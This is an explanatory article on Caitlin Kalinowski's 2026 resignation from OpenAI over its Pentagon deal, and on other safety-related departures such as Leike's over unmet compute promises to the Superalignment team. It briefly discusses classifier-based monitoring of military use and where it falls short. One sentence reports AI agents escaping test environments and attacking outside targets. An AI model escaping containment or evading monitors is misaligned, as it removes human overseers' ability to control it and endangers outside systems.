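# Caitlin Kalinowski's 2026 resignation and other departures from OpenAI on principle

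## OpenAI's structure and what counts as leaving on principle

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics operations, resigned over how the company had made its agreement with the Pentagon. Other employees, before and since, have left with public objections about safety, governance or what had become of the company's mission. Most of OpenAI's cofounders have also left, for various reasons. People disagree about why all of them left and whether OpenAI changed its conduct as a result. Many of the objections are based on promises that OpenAI wrote into its own structure, so this section describes that structure first.

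### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the announcement for the Future of Life Institute, includes the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own website, the phrase now ends at "as possible". The difference proves little, but arguments about OpenAI's mission often depend on wording like this.

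OpenAI's Charter, a one-page statement of principles published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own). It also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Its most unusual commitment is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

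This promise is loose because OpenAI itself decides which rivals count as value-aligned and estimates the odds, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. An employee who thinks the company has betrayed the Charter will therefore struggle to point to a broken clause, as one could with a contract, and usually has to argue that the company violated its spirit.

In March 2019 the cost of computing led OpenAI to create a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, which was 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, and everything above the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without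 a stake could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even at their own financial expense. OpenAI LP then had around 100 staff, and the company described its work as developing new technologies, "not commercial products". These terms may explain some of the bitterness when people who had joined under them later resigned.

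### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive. In a statement that day, the directors gave as their reason that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Besides Altman and Brockman, the board consisted of Sutskever, by then chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman lost the chairmanship in the same announcement and quit within hours. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that it had hired both men. According to Good Morning America, both were back at OpenAI four days after the firing, Altman as chief executive. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* counts five days and notes that the return followed protests by employees. Sutskever, who had helped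 to remove Altman, signed the staff letter that called for his return.

There is less evidence than one might expect that Altman's firing was about safety. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI released, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses and attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. The firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a weaker finding than that the removal was wrong.

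That summary comes from the company that rehired Altman, but sworn testimony from the 2026 trial over Musk's lawsuit broadly fits WilmerHale's account that the quarrel was about trust. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). But trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests, because directors cannot supervise safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

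The crisis also showed that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out once the staff and Microsoft had taken his side.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI next set out to replace the capped-profit arm. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but after a dispute in which former employees took part, OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the company had completed the change on 28 October 2025. The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors and can replace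 them at any time.

OpenAI no longer caps shareholders' returns. According to its *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold conventional stock. At the closing, the Foundation had 26 per cent, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. By the end of 2025 the stake was worth about $167 billion, including rights to further shares, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In June 2026 the company filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

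The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before they agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation must also publish the Charter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to any change in the corporation's mission.

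These controls are strong on paper, but their weakness is that the Foundation and the corporation it controls have mostly the same directors. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also took a seat on the corporation's board. The agreements required only one more director to give up the second seat within a year.

It is harder to say what remains of the Charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), from April 2026, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop and assist is not among them, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. Altman did write that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter was still on the company's website in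 June 2026, and its principles still bind the corporation under the Delaware conditions. So OpenAI has stopped repeating the promise but has not revoked it. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows a similar change in 2024, when the company cut its mission statement to a single sentence that does not mention safety.

### Which exits count

A *departure on principle* is a voluntary exit for which the person publicly gives an objection to the organisation's conduct as a main reason. A *protest resignation* is a departure on principle that is aimed at one identifiable decision and announced at the time. Brockman's exit in 2023 is an example. On the day the chief executive was fired, Brockman wrote to employees, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Brockman was defending the chief executive, had just lost the chairmanship, and came back within the week.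 The exit still counts because the definition covers people with mixed motives and people whose cause one may think mistaken.

Other kinds of exit can look similar from outside:

- In a dismissal the organisation makes the decision. Altman's removal in 2023 involved plenty of principle on several sides, but Altman did not choose to go.
- Poaching means that a rival hires someone away with better pay, more computing power or a grander title. An objector may also have a rival's offer in hand, and then the case turns on which reason the person gives in public.
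- Illness, and family reasons with it, may end a career at a company the person still admires.
- A reorganisation can abolish a job, and its holder may leave simply because there is no work left to do. If the person says that abolishing the team was wrong, the exit becomes one on principle.
- A silent exit is one for which the person gives no public reason, or only thanks.

Departures without a public explanation are the hardest to classify. Some of these people surely had objections, and anyone who has signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids former employees to criticise the company, has a strong reason to say nothing. Any count of departures on principle is therefore probably too low. It can also wrongly include people who left for other reasons, since someone who leaves to start a competing company gains by presenting the move as a matter of conscience. Public statements are imperfect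 evidence of motive, but without them any classification would be a guess.

Safety researchers who leave an AI company don't always leave over safety, though observers tend to assume they do. They also get job offers, fall out with managers and grow tired, like anyone else. At a company where 15 per cent of staff leave each year, a safety team of 40 would lose six people a year without any dispute over safety, and a newspaper could report those departures as an exodus. A list of departing safety staff would also miss resignations from other teams, such as that of Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics.

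### Exit, voice and the test of influence

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who think an organisation is in decline can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or object from within, which he called voice. Managers find exit hard to ignore but learn little from it about what to fix. They learn more from voice, but can dismiss it unless the speaker might really leave. Hirschman worried that the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics when it needs them. Someone who leaves on principle combines exit and voice by using the departure to make an objection heard. OpenAI's staff also have a formal channel for voice, an anonymous whistleblower hotline that the board announced when WilmerHale finished its review.

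A change that follows a resignation may have had another cause. The test of influence is to check four things before crediting the resignation: whether the change came after it, whether a documented link connects the two, whether rival causes are weaker, and whether the change lasted.

In an invented example, a company sells software to hospitals. On 1 March its head of testing, Ana Ruiz, publicly resigns because the company ships updates without outside review. On 15 April the company announces that outside reviewers will check every update, and the press credits Ruiz. But the company's files include a letter dated 20 January in which its largest customer threatens to cancel on 30 April unless reviews begin. The managers' memo approving the reviews cites that deadline and does not mention Ruiz. The reviews are still running a year later, but no document links them to her resignation, and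 the customer's earlier threat was a much stronger cause. Ruiz was right about the problem, but there is no evidence that she affected the outcome.

If instead the customer's deadline were 30 September, and the memo recorded that managers wanted to start at once because staff kept asking about Ruiz, the resignation would get credit for bringing the reviews forward by about five months, but not for the reviews themselves. Influence is often partial like this, and a yes-or-no answer would miss it.

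The test is deliberately strict. Companies have little reason to write down that a resignation influenced them, so a missing document shows only that influence is unproven. The first question also misses threats to resign that worked, because nobody left. Some links are documented, however. The Delaware statement on the 2025 restructuring attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and an account that gave former employees the main credit would have to address that.

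People who argue about the departures from OpenAI hold one or more of four positions. Some say the company made a grave decision in the wrong way, whatever the merits of the decision itself. Some say it gave products and speed the staff, computing power and attention that safety work needed. Some say it put revenue ahead of its founding mission to benefit humanity and came to act like any other business. Others disagree with all three criticisms and say that turnover is ordinary, because a fast-growing company whose staff every rival wants to hire will lose many people for reasons unrelated to principle.

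## Kalinowski's objection to how the Pentagon deal was made

Kalinowski resigned because she thought OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon, and had announced the deal, before thinking hard enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. She accepted that AI has a place in national security, and she wrote that she respected Altman. Whether her criticism was right depends on how fast the deal came together and what OpenAI had settled before announcing it.

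### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's deal

The deal grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a rival AI company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026), Anthropic had won a $200 million contract in July 2025 and was the only AI company cleared to work on the Pentagon's classified networks. It then spent several weeks in tense talks over how the military could keep using its models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed use "for all lawful purposes", without exceptions. Defense officials argued that they needed this flexibility, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

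The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. A supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes" leaves them to Congress, the courts and Pentagon policy, any of which can change them, while one that writes in its own exceptions keeps a veto over some uses the law allows. Officials could reasonably object to a private company holding that veto over military operations, and a company could reasonably doubt that the law had caught up with what its models can do.

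The talks collapsed at the end of February. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical woke". Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk to national security, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, so Pentagon vendors and contractors had to certify that they did not use its models. Within hours, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had struck a deal of its own, which would put its models on the classified network.

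Accounts of the dates differ. The Next Web dates Trump's order to 28 February, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is itself dated 28 February and places the deal a day earlier. If the deal followed the order by a few hours, both probably happened on Friday 27 February. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) also places OpenAI's announcement only hours after Anthropic's refusal, and Kalinowski complained about this haste.

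OpenAI published its terms on Saturday 28 February. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* that some employees and outside observers criticised the company for stepping in after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Customers reacted too, with removals of the ChatGPT app reportedly jumping 295 per cent and Claude taking first place in the US App Store. Altman conceded that the deal was "definitely rushed" and that its rollout looked "opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on surveillance to the contract.

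Kalinowski announced her resignation five days after that, on Saturday 7 March, in posts on X and LinkedIn. OpenAI confirmed her departure the same day and defended the agreement. By Monday 9 March, Fortune's technology newsletter was describing her exit as one of the deal's consequences (Oreskovic, 2026, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*). OpenAI had also by then issued a second statement, about what her job had been.

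### Her job at OpenAI

Kalinowski had spent her career in hardware. She worked at Apple for nearly six years, where she was a technical lead on the Mac Pro and MacBook Air. She then spent more than nine years working on virtual reality headsets at Oculus, which Meta owns, and close to two and a half years leading the hardware work on Meta's augmented reality glasses. Meta unveiled the prototype, called Orion, in September 2024, and Mobile World Live reported her move to OpenAI that November. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was joining "to lead robotics and consumer hardware", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Meta Augmented Reality Vet Caitlin Kalinowski to Head Robotics Project*.

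The press probably took her title from that phrase. TechRadar called her OpenAI's head of robotics, and ARY News used a similar title in its headline, *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*. The Next Web went further and called her the company's most senior hardware executive.

OpenAI disputed the title in its statement of 9 March, which The Decoder added to the top of its report, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Kalinowski "was not the head of all robotics", the company wrote. She was responsible for hardware and operations within the Robotics Division, which Aditya Ramesh led. She was not a researcher and did not run robotics engineering. Another executive, Peter Welinder, was responsible for consumer hardware.

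OpenAI seems to be right about this. Goldman had already written on 7 March that Kalinowski led the hardware and robotics operations teams and that OpenAI had hired her to work under Ramesh. NPR described her as a member of technical staff. Kalinowski described a broader role in her own 2024 announcement, and OpenAI did not explain in its statement whether her job had shrunk since then or whether she had made it sound broader than it was.

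Her job was still substantial. She hired people for the robotics organisation as it grew and helped build up a San Francisco laboratory where about 100 data collectors trained a robotic arm to do household chores.

Kalinowski's exact position affects how much weight her account deserves. Someone in charge of robot hardware has good reason to think about machines that can hurt people, and knows more than most about how software ends up inside them. But Kalinowski did not claim in her posts to have taken part in the Pentagon negotiations, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the company's deliberation she saw. She may have known that colleagues raised objections and lost, or she may equally have learned of the deal when everyone else did. In its correction, OpenAI addressed only her rank and did not deny that the deal was hurried.

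### What she said and what she left out

Kalinowski made two claims, and press reports tended to run them together.

In her first post, Kalinowski wrote that two uses of AI, surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation, "deserved more deliberation than they got". In a follow-up post the same day, she wrote that OpenAI had "rushed" the announcement "without the guardrails defined". She called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and added that such matters were too important for anyone to hurry either the deal or the announcement.

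Either claim could be true without the other. OpenAI could have written down every limit before the announcement and still have given the limits too little thought. The claim about deliberation is harder to check, because OpenAI did not say in its post about the deal who at the company saw the terms, what objections they raised or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the agreement. The claim about guardrails is easier to check, because OpenAI published part of the contract.

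Kalinowski did not write that the contract permitted surveillance or autonomous weapons, though headlines about her resignation could give the impression that she had accused OpenAI of agreeing to both. Nor did she call on OpenAI to cancel the contract or write that Anthropic had been right to refuse. She said her decision was "about principle, not people" and expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team", which sets her apart from the former directors who testified in 2026 about Altman's honesty. Her posts offer little support for opposing all military uses of AI or for the view that OpenAI's leaders acted in bad faith.

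Her restraint makes the objection easier to defend, but the objection lacks detail. Her public case consisted of a few short posts, and Reuters could not immediately reach her for more, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. She did not explain who had rushed the decision or what proper deliberation would have looked like. Her posts are compatible with remedies as different as a week's delay, a board vote and a consultation with staff.

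Even so, she clearly left in protest. She gave her objection to a single decision as her reason, and she announced her resignation eight days after OpenAI reached the deal.

### The agreement as it stood on 28 February

In its post on the agreement, OpenAI listed three red lines, or uses of its technology that it rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. It also published the part of the contract that it considered relevant. That part opens with the wording Hegseth had wanted from Anthropic, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", in line with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The limits that follow are looser than the red lines.

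| Use | OpenAI's red line | Contract language published on 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as consistent with a list of existing laws and orders |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
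| Automated decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |

The red lines are absolute, while the contract language depends on rules made elsewhere. Suppose Pentagon policy lets a missile defense system fire without a person approving each shot. OpenAI's second red line would forbid its model from directing that system. The weapons clause would not, because no rule requires human control in that case. The contract also requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, under a Pentagon directive of January 2023, but testing whether a weapon works as intended does not ensure that a person controls it.

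The surveillance clause had a similar gap, because it guaranteed judicial oversight only where existing law already did. It required intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Fourth Amendment often requires a warrant for a search, and the 1978 act set up a special court that approves certain kinds of spying. But Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, does not itself require a judge's approval. A separate sentence barred domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws.

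The Decoder described the "all lawful use" language as softer than what Anthropic had demanded and open to interpretation. It also reported that the government wanted the same wording to be standard for every AI company it works with.

OpenAI answered that the contract was only one of several protections, which together firmly upheld the red lines. It ran the models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. It kept full control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around a model. These include classifiers, automated filters that check how people are using the model, which OpenAI said would let it verify for itself that nobody crossed the red lines. Engineers with security clearance would work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the government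 broke the terms. The company concluded that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

Cloud-only deployment limits how weapons can use OpenAI's models. A drone that loses its connection cannot use a model in a data centre, and OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a weapon with a reliable link could in principle take instructions from a distant model. But the link would run through OpenAI's systems, where its filters and staff might detect this use.

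The same safeguards are weaker against surveillance, which can be done in the cloud without special hardware. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a thousand messages may be doing lawful foreign intelligence or unlawful domestic spying, and the request can look the same either way. A filter can check the request and the answer, but usually not how the analyst got the messages or what happens to the summary. For surveillance, OpenAI relied more on the law and on the Pentagon's assurance that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it.

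OpenAI also addressed the worry that the government might change the rules. It said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. The published language only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a weapon needs human control. Other parts of the contract may settle the matter.

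### Had OpenAI defined the guardrails?

If Kalinowski meant that OpenAI had no guardrails when it announced the deal, she was wrong. One day later, the company published three red lines, several contract clauses and a description of its technical safeguards. The clauses were part of the agreement, so they presumably existed when Altman announced it. OpenAI also wrote that it had at first held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready, and that it had been working on them since. If so, preparation began well before the final week.

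Her claim is stronger if "defined" means clear enough for an employee or a member of the public to tell what the Pentagon could and could not do. The terms of 28 February did not meet that standard. The contract clauses did not match the red lines, and a reader had to trust OpenAI's technical measures to make up the difference. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance wording two days later, which suggests that it also thought the first version could be clearer.

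Kalinowski did not explain the timing of her resignation, which came after OpenAI had improved the terms. Most likely, the better terms did not address her complaint. If the mistake was announcing the deal before working out its limits, then adding limits after the announcement repeated it. She may also have decided to leave earlier and needed a few days to arrange it.

Altman agreed that the deal was rushed, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the rush did any harm. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, which gave it a reason to move quickly. It asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI lab and to try to resolve things with Anthropic, and it told officials that Anthropic did not deserve the supply-chain label. On this view, a fast deal with sound protections was better than a slow one, and the rush mostly hurt how the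 deal looked.

That defence is reasonable if the protections are sound, but a company needs time to find out whether they are. Lawyers, engineers and safety staff might have caught the mismatch between the red lines and the clauses if they had argued over the contract for a few more days. The stakes were also unusually high, because much of what the military does on a classified network stays secret, and outsiders would have few chances to spot a mistake later.

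OpenAI's reply on 7 March did not address Kalinowski's charge that it had settled its red lines too fast, though its chief executive had already conceded a good part of that charge. The company instead answered the charge that it had no red lines. A spokesperson said that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and restated two red lines, "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", without the word "mass", which had qualified the surveillance red line a week earlier. The spokesperson also acknowledged that people had strong views and promised more discussion with employees, government, civil society and communities around the world.

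Kalinowski was right that OpenAI hurried, and partly right that it had left the guardrails unclear. Her claim that the two issues got too little deliberation is plausible, given how quickly the deal followed Anthropic's refusal, but outsiders can't confirm it without knowing what OpenAI's leaders discussed beforehand.

### What she has done since

When she resigned, Kalinowski wrote that she was "taking a little time" but remained focused on "building responsible physical AI", meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that she joined Anthropic in August 2026. *Former OpenAI Robotics Head Caitlin Kalinowski Joins Anthropic*, a short item on the news aggregator Daily News, adds that she joined as a member of the technical staff to do research. Neither article quotes her or Anthropic, so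 these details are less certain than those of her resignation.

Kalinowski's reported move to Anthropic fits her stated objection, though it cannot prove that the objection was her only motive. She resigned five months before the reported move, and there is no public sign that she had an offer in March. Anthropic was also an awkward choice, because it was still dealing with the Pentagon's blacklist in early August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. A sceptic could still say that she left for OpenAI's main competitor, as many engineers do, and that principle made a convenient explanation. The IT168 article treats her move as part of a wider contest for talent, and it cites a February 2026 report by the data firm SignalFire which found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic's were to join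 OpenAI.

By November 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the stand-alone robotics team that Kalinowski left, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). The researchers moved to OpenAI's main research group, and the applied robotics and hardware teams went to a larger organisation under Greg Brockman. OpenAI said that it was still committed to robots, but that a separate team was unnecessary because its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved able to control them directly. The company was also under pressure to cut costs and concentrate on a few core products. The reorganisation came eight months after Kalinowski left, and OpenAI's explanation did not connect it with her resignation.

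## Those who left saying safety came second

Kalinowski objected to how OpenAI had made one contract. Several people who left before and after her complained more broadly that OpenAI puts products and speed ahead of safety. The strongest form of their argument is that OpenAI is building systems it does not yet know how to control, that it has financial and competitive incentives to go faster, and that the people it hired to make those systems safe could not correct this from inside.

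OpenAI has more or less granted the first part. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that OpenAI had no solution for steering them. The second part is true of most businesses in a race. The dispute is mainly over the third, and the people who left had tried to change things from inside, so their evidence is worth examining closely.

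### A loss of trust in the leadership

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, studying how companies and governments should handle advanced AI, and quit in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that he also refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which put a large amount of his money at risk. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right.

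Kokotajlo explained his reasons more fully that August in an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He believed that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. His doubts began before the board crisis of November 2023, but the crisis "sealed the deal" because three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. It felt to him as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the crisis, though he admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

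The most concrete evidence Kokotajlo gave was that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. Goldman names eight people who left besides Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo, which identifies 11 of the roughly 14 departures. At 15 per cent annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose four or five people in a year. This group lost about 14 in several months, so ordinary turnover is a poor explanation.

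But the count does not show why they left. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for all of them and nobody had coordinated the departures: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." Some may have left because OpenAI had broken up their team, and others because a rival made a better offer. He also said some safety researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so OpenAI probably lost less research than the loss of a team would suggest.

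Kokotajlo argued that what counts as reasonable inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and what they stand to gain, so it is unsurprising when AI companies conclude that their winning the race to AGI would benefit humanity. His argument does not require anyone at OpenAI to have acted in bad faith. If he is right, this explains why objecting from inside so often fails. Managers can listen to a safety researcher, sincerely believe they have weighed the objection, and still reach the answer that suits the company.

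In August 2024 Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and said that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo called the company's opposition in some sense a betrayal of a 2022 plan for AI companies to evaluate the long-term risks, promise in advance how they would react if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and let lawmakers use those promises as a template. Unlike the argument about culture, this one concerns whether OpenAI would let outsiders correct it once insiders had failed. It is also weaker, because a company can oppose one bill without opposing regulation in general.

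A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, but did not address the head count. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, eminent researchers outside the company, thought that the AI safety community exaggerated the threat and that AGI was still decades away. If they were right, OpenAI lost little when its AGI safety staff left.

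That answer has become harder to defend. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were escaping the closed environments where companies tested them and attacking outside targets, according to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP report in Japan Today. Controlling those agents had become a practical problem, whether or not they count as AGI.

### The promise of 20 per cent

Jan Leike's complaint is the easiest to check. He was OpenAI's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week without criticising the company. On 17 May 2024 Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman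 and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute" (computing power).

Many alignment experiments involve training or running large models, so a team without enough chips may be unable to test good ideas. OpenAI seemed to understand this in July 2023, when it promised the new team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The team was supposed to solve the problem within four years.

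Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported four days after Leike's posts that the company had never kept this promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it got far less, through the ordinary budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

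All of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for equity they had already earned. Five said the shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the one member with enough influence to win arguments over it. But another said the team had been short from the beginning. If that source is right, the crisis can't explain the broken promise, and OpenAI may never have budgeted to keep it.

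It was also unclear what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said the company never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent of computing power, and listed several possible readings.

| Reading of the promise | Due to the team in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent in each of four years | 20 units |
| 5 per cent a year for four years | 5 units |
| 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years, then the rest | 1 or 2 units |

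In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In it, four people who worked on or closely with the team said that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, and one researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Zvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

The promised 20 per cent and the reported 1 or 2 per cent are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, which was probably growing. If the total had doubled from 100 to 200 units, 1 to 2 per cent would be 2 to 4 units. That falls far short of the promise on the first reading and somewhat short on the second, but it satisfies the third. But the third reading depends on a huge allocation in the fourth year, and OpenAI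 dissolved the team in its first year. The company could still claim to have kept its word if it gave the missing compute to alignment research elsewhere, but it would need to publish the figures.

When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her answer is more damaging than any of these percentages, because an executive who thought the company was keeping its promise on a slower schedule would presumably have said so. OpenAI disputes a related claim that it reserved the better hardware for work that made money.

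Leike told the New Yorker that the Superalignment team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The promise of extra chips may therefore have kept researchers at OpenAI who would otherwise have left. Any who stayed for that reason have a fair grievance, even if nobody can say how much the chips would have improved safety.

Lawfare, which covers law and national security, went further, saying that the best explanation for the end of the team seemed to be that OpenAI was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". The evidence does not show this, because a company can take a risk seriously and still allocate its chips badly, or believe that a different kind of safety work will do more good.

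Altman and Brockman suggested the latter in their reply to Leike on X, where they thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes their plan as putting much more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to control future ones. Altman later told the New Yorker that much of traditional AI safety did not suit his "vibes", according to Tech Brew. He said OpenAI would instead run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones, but gave no details.

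Leike's narrower claim is well supported. His team kept losing out on computing power after the company had publicly promised that the team would not have to compete for it on ordinary terms. His broader claim, that safety came second across the company, depends partly on whether testing current models counts as a substitute for the research his team had planned.

### Pressures on every AI company

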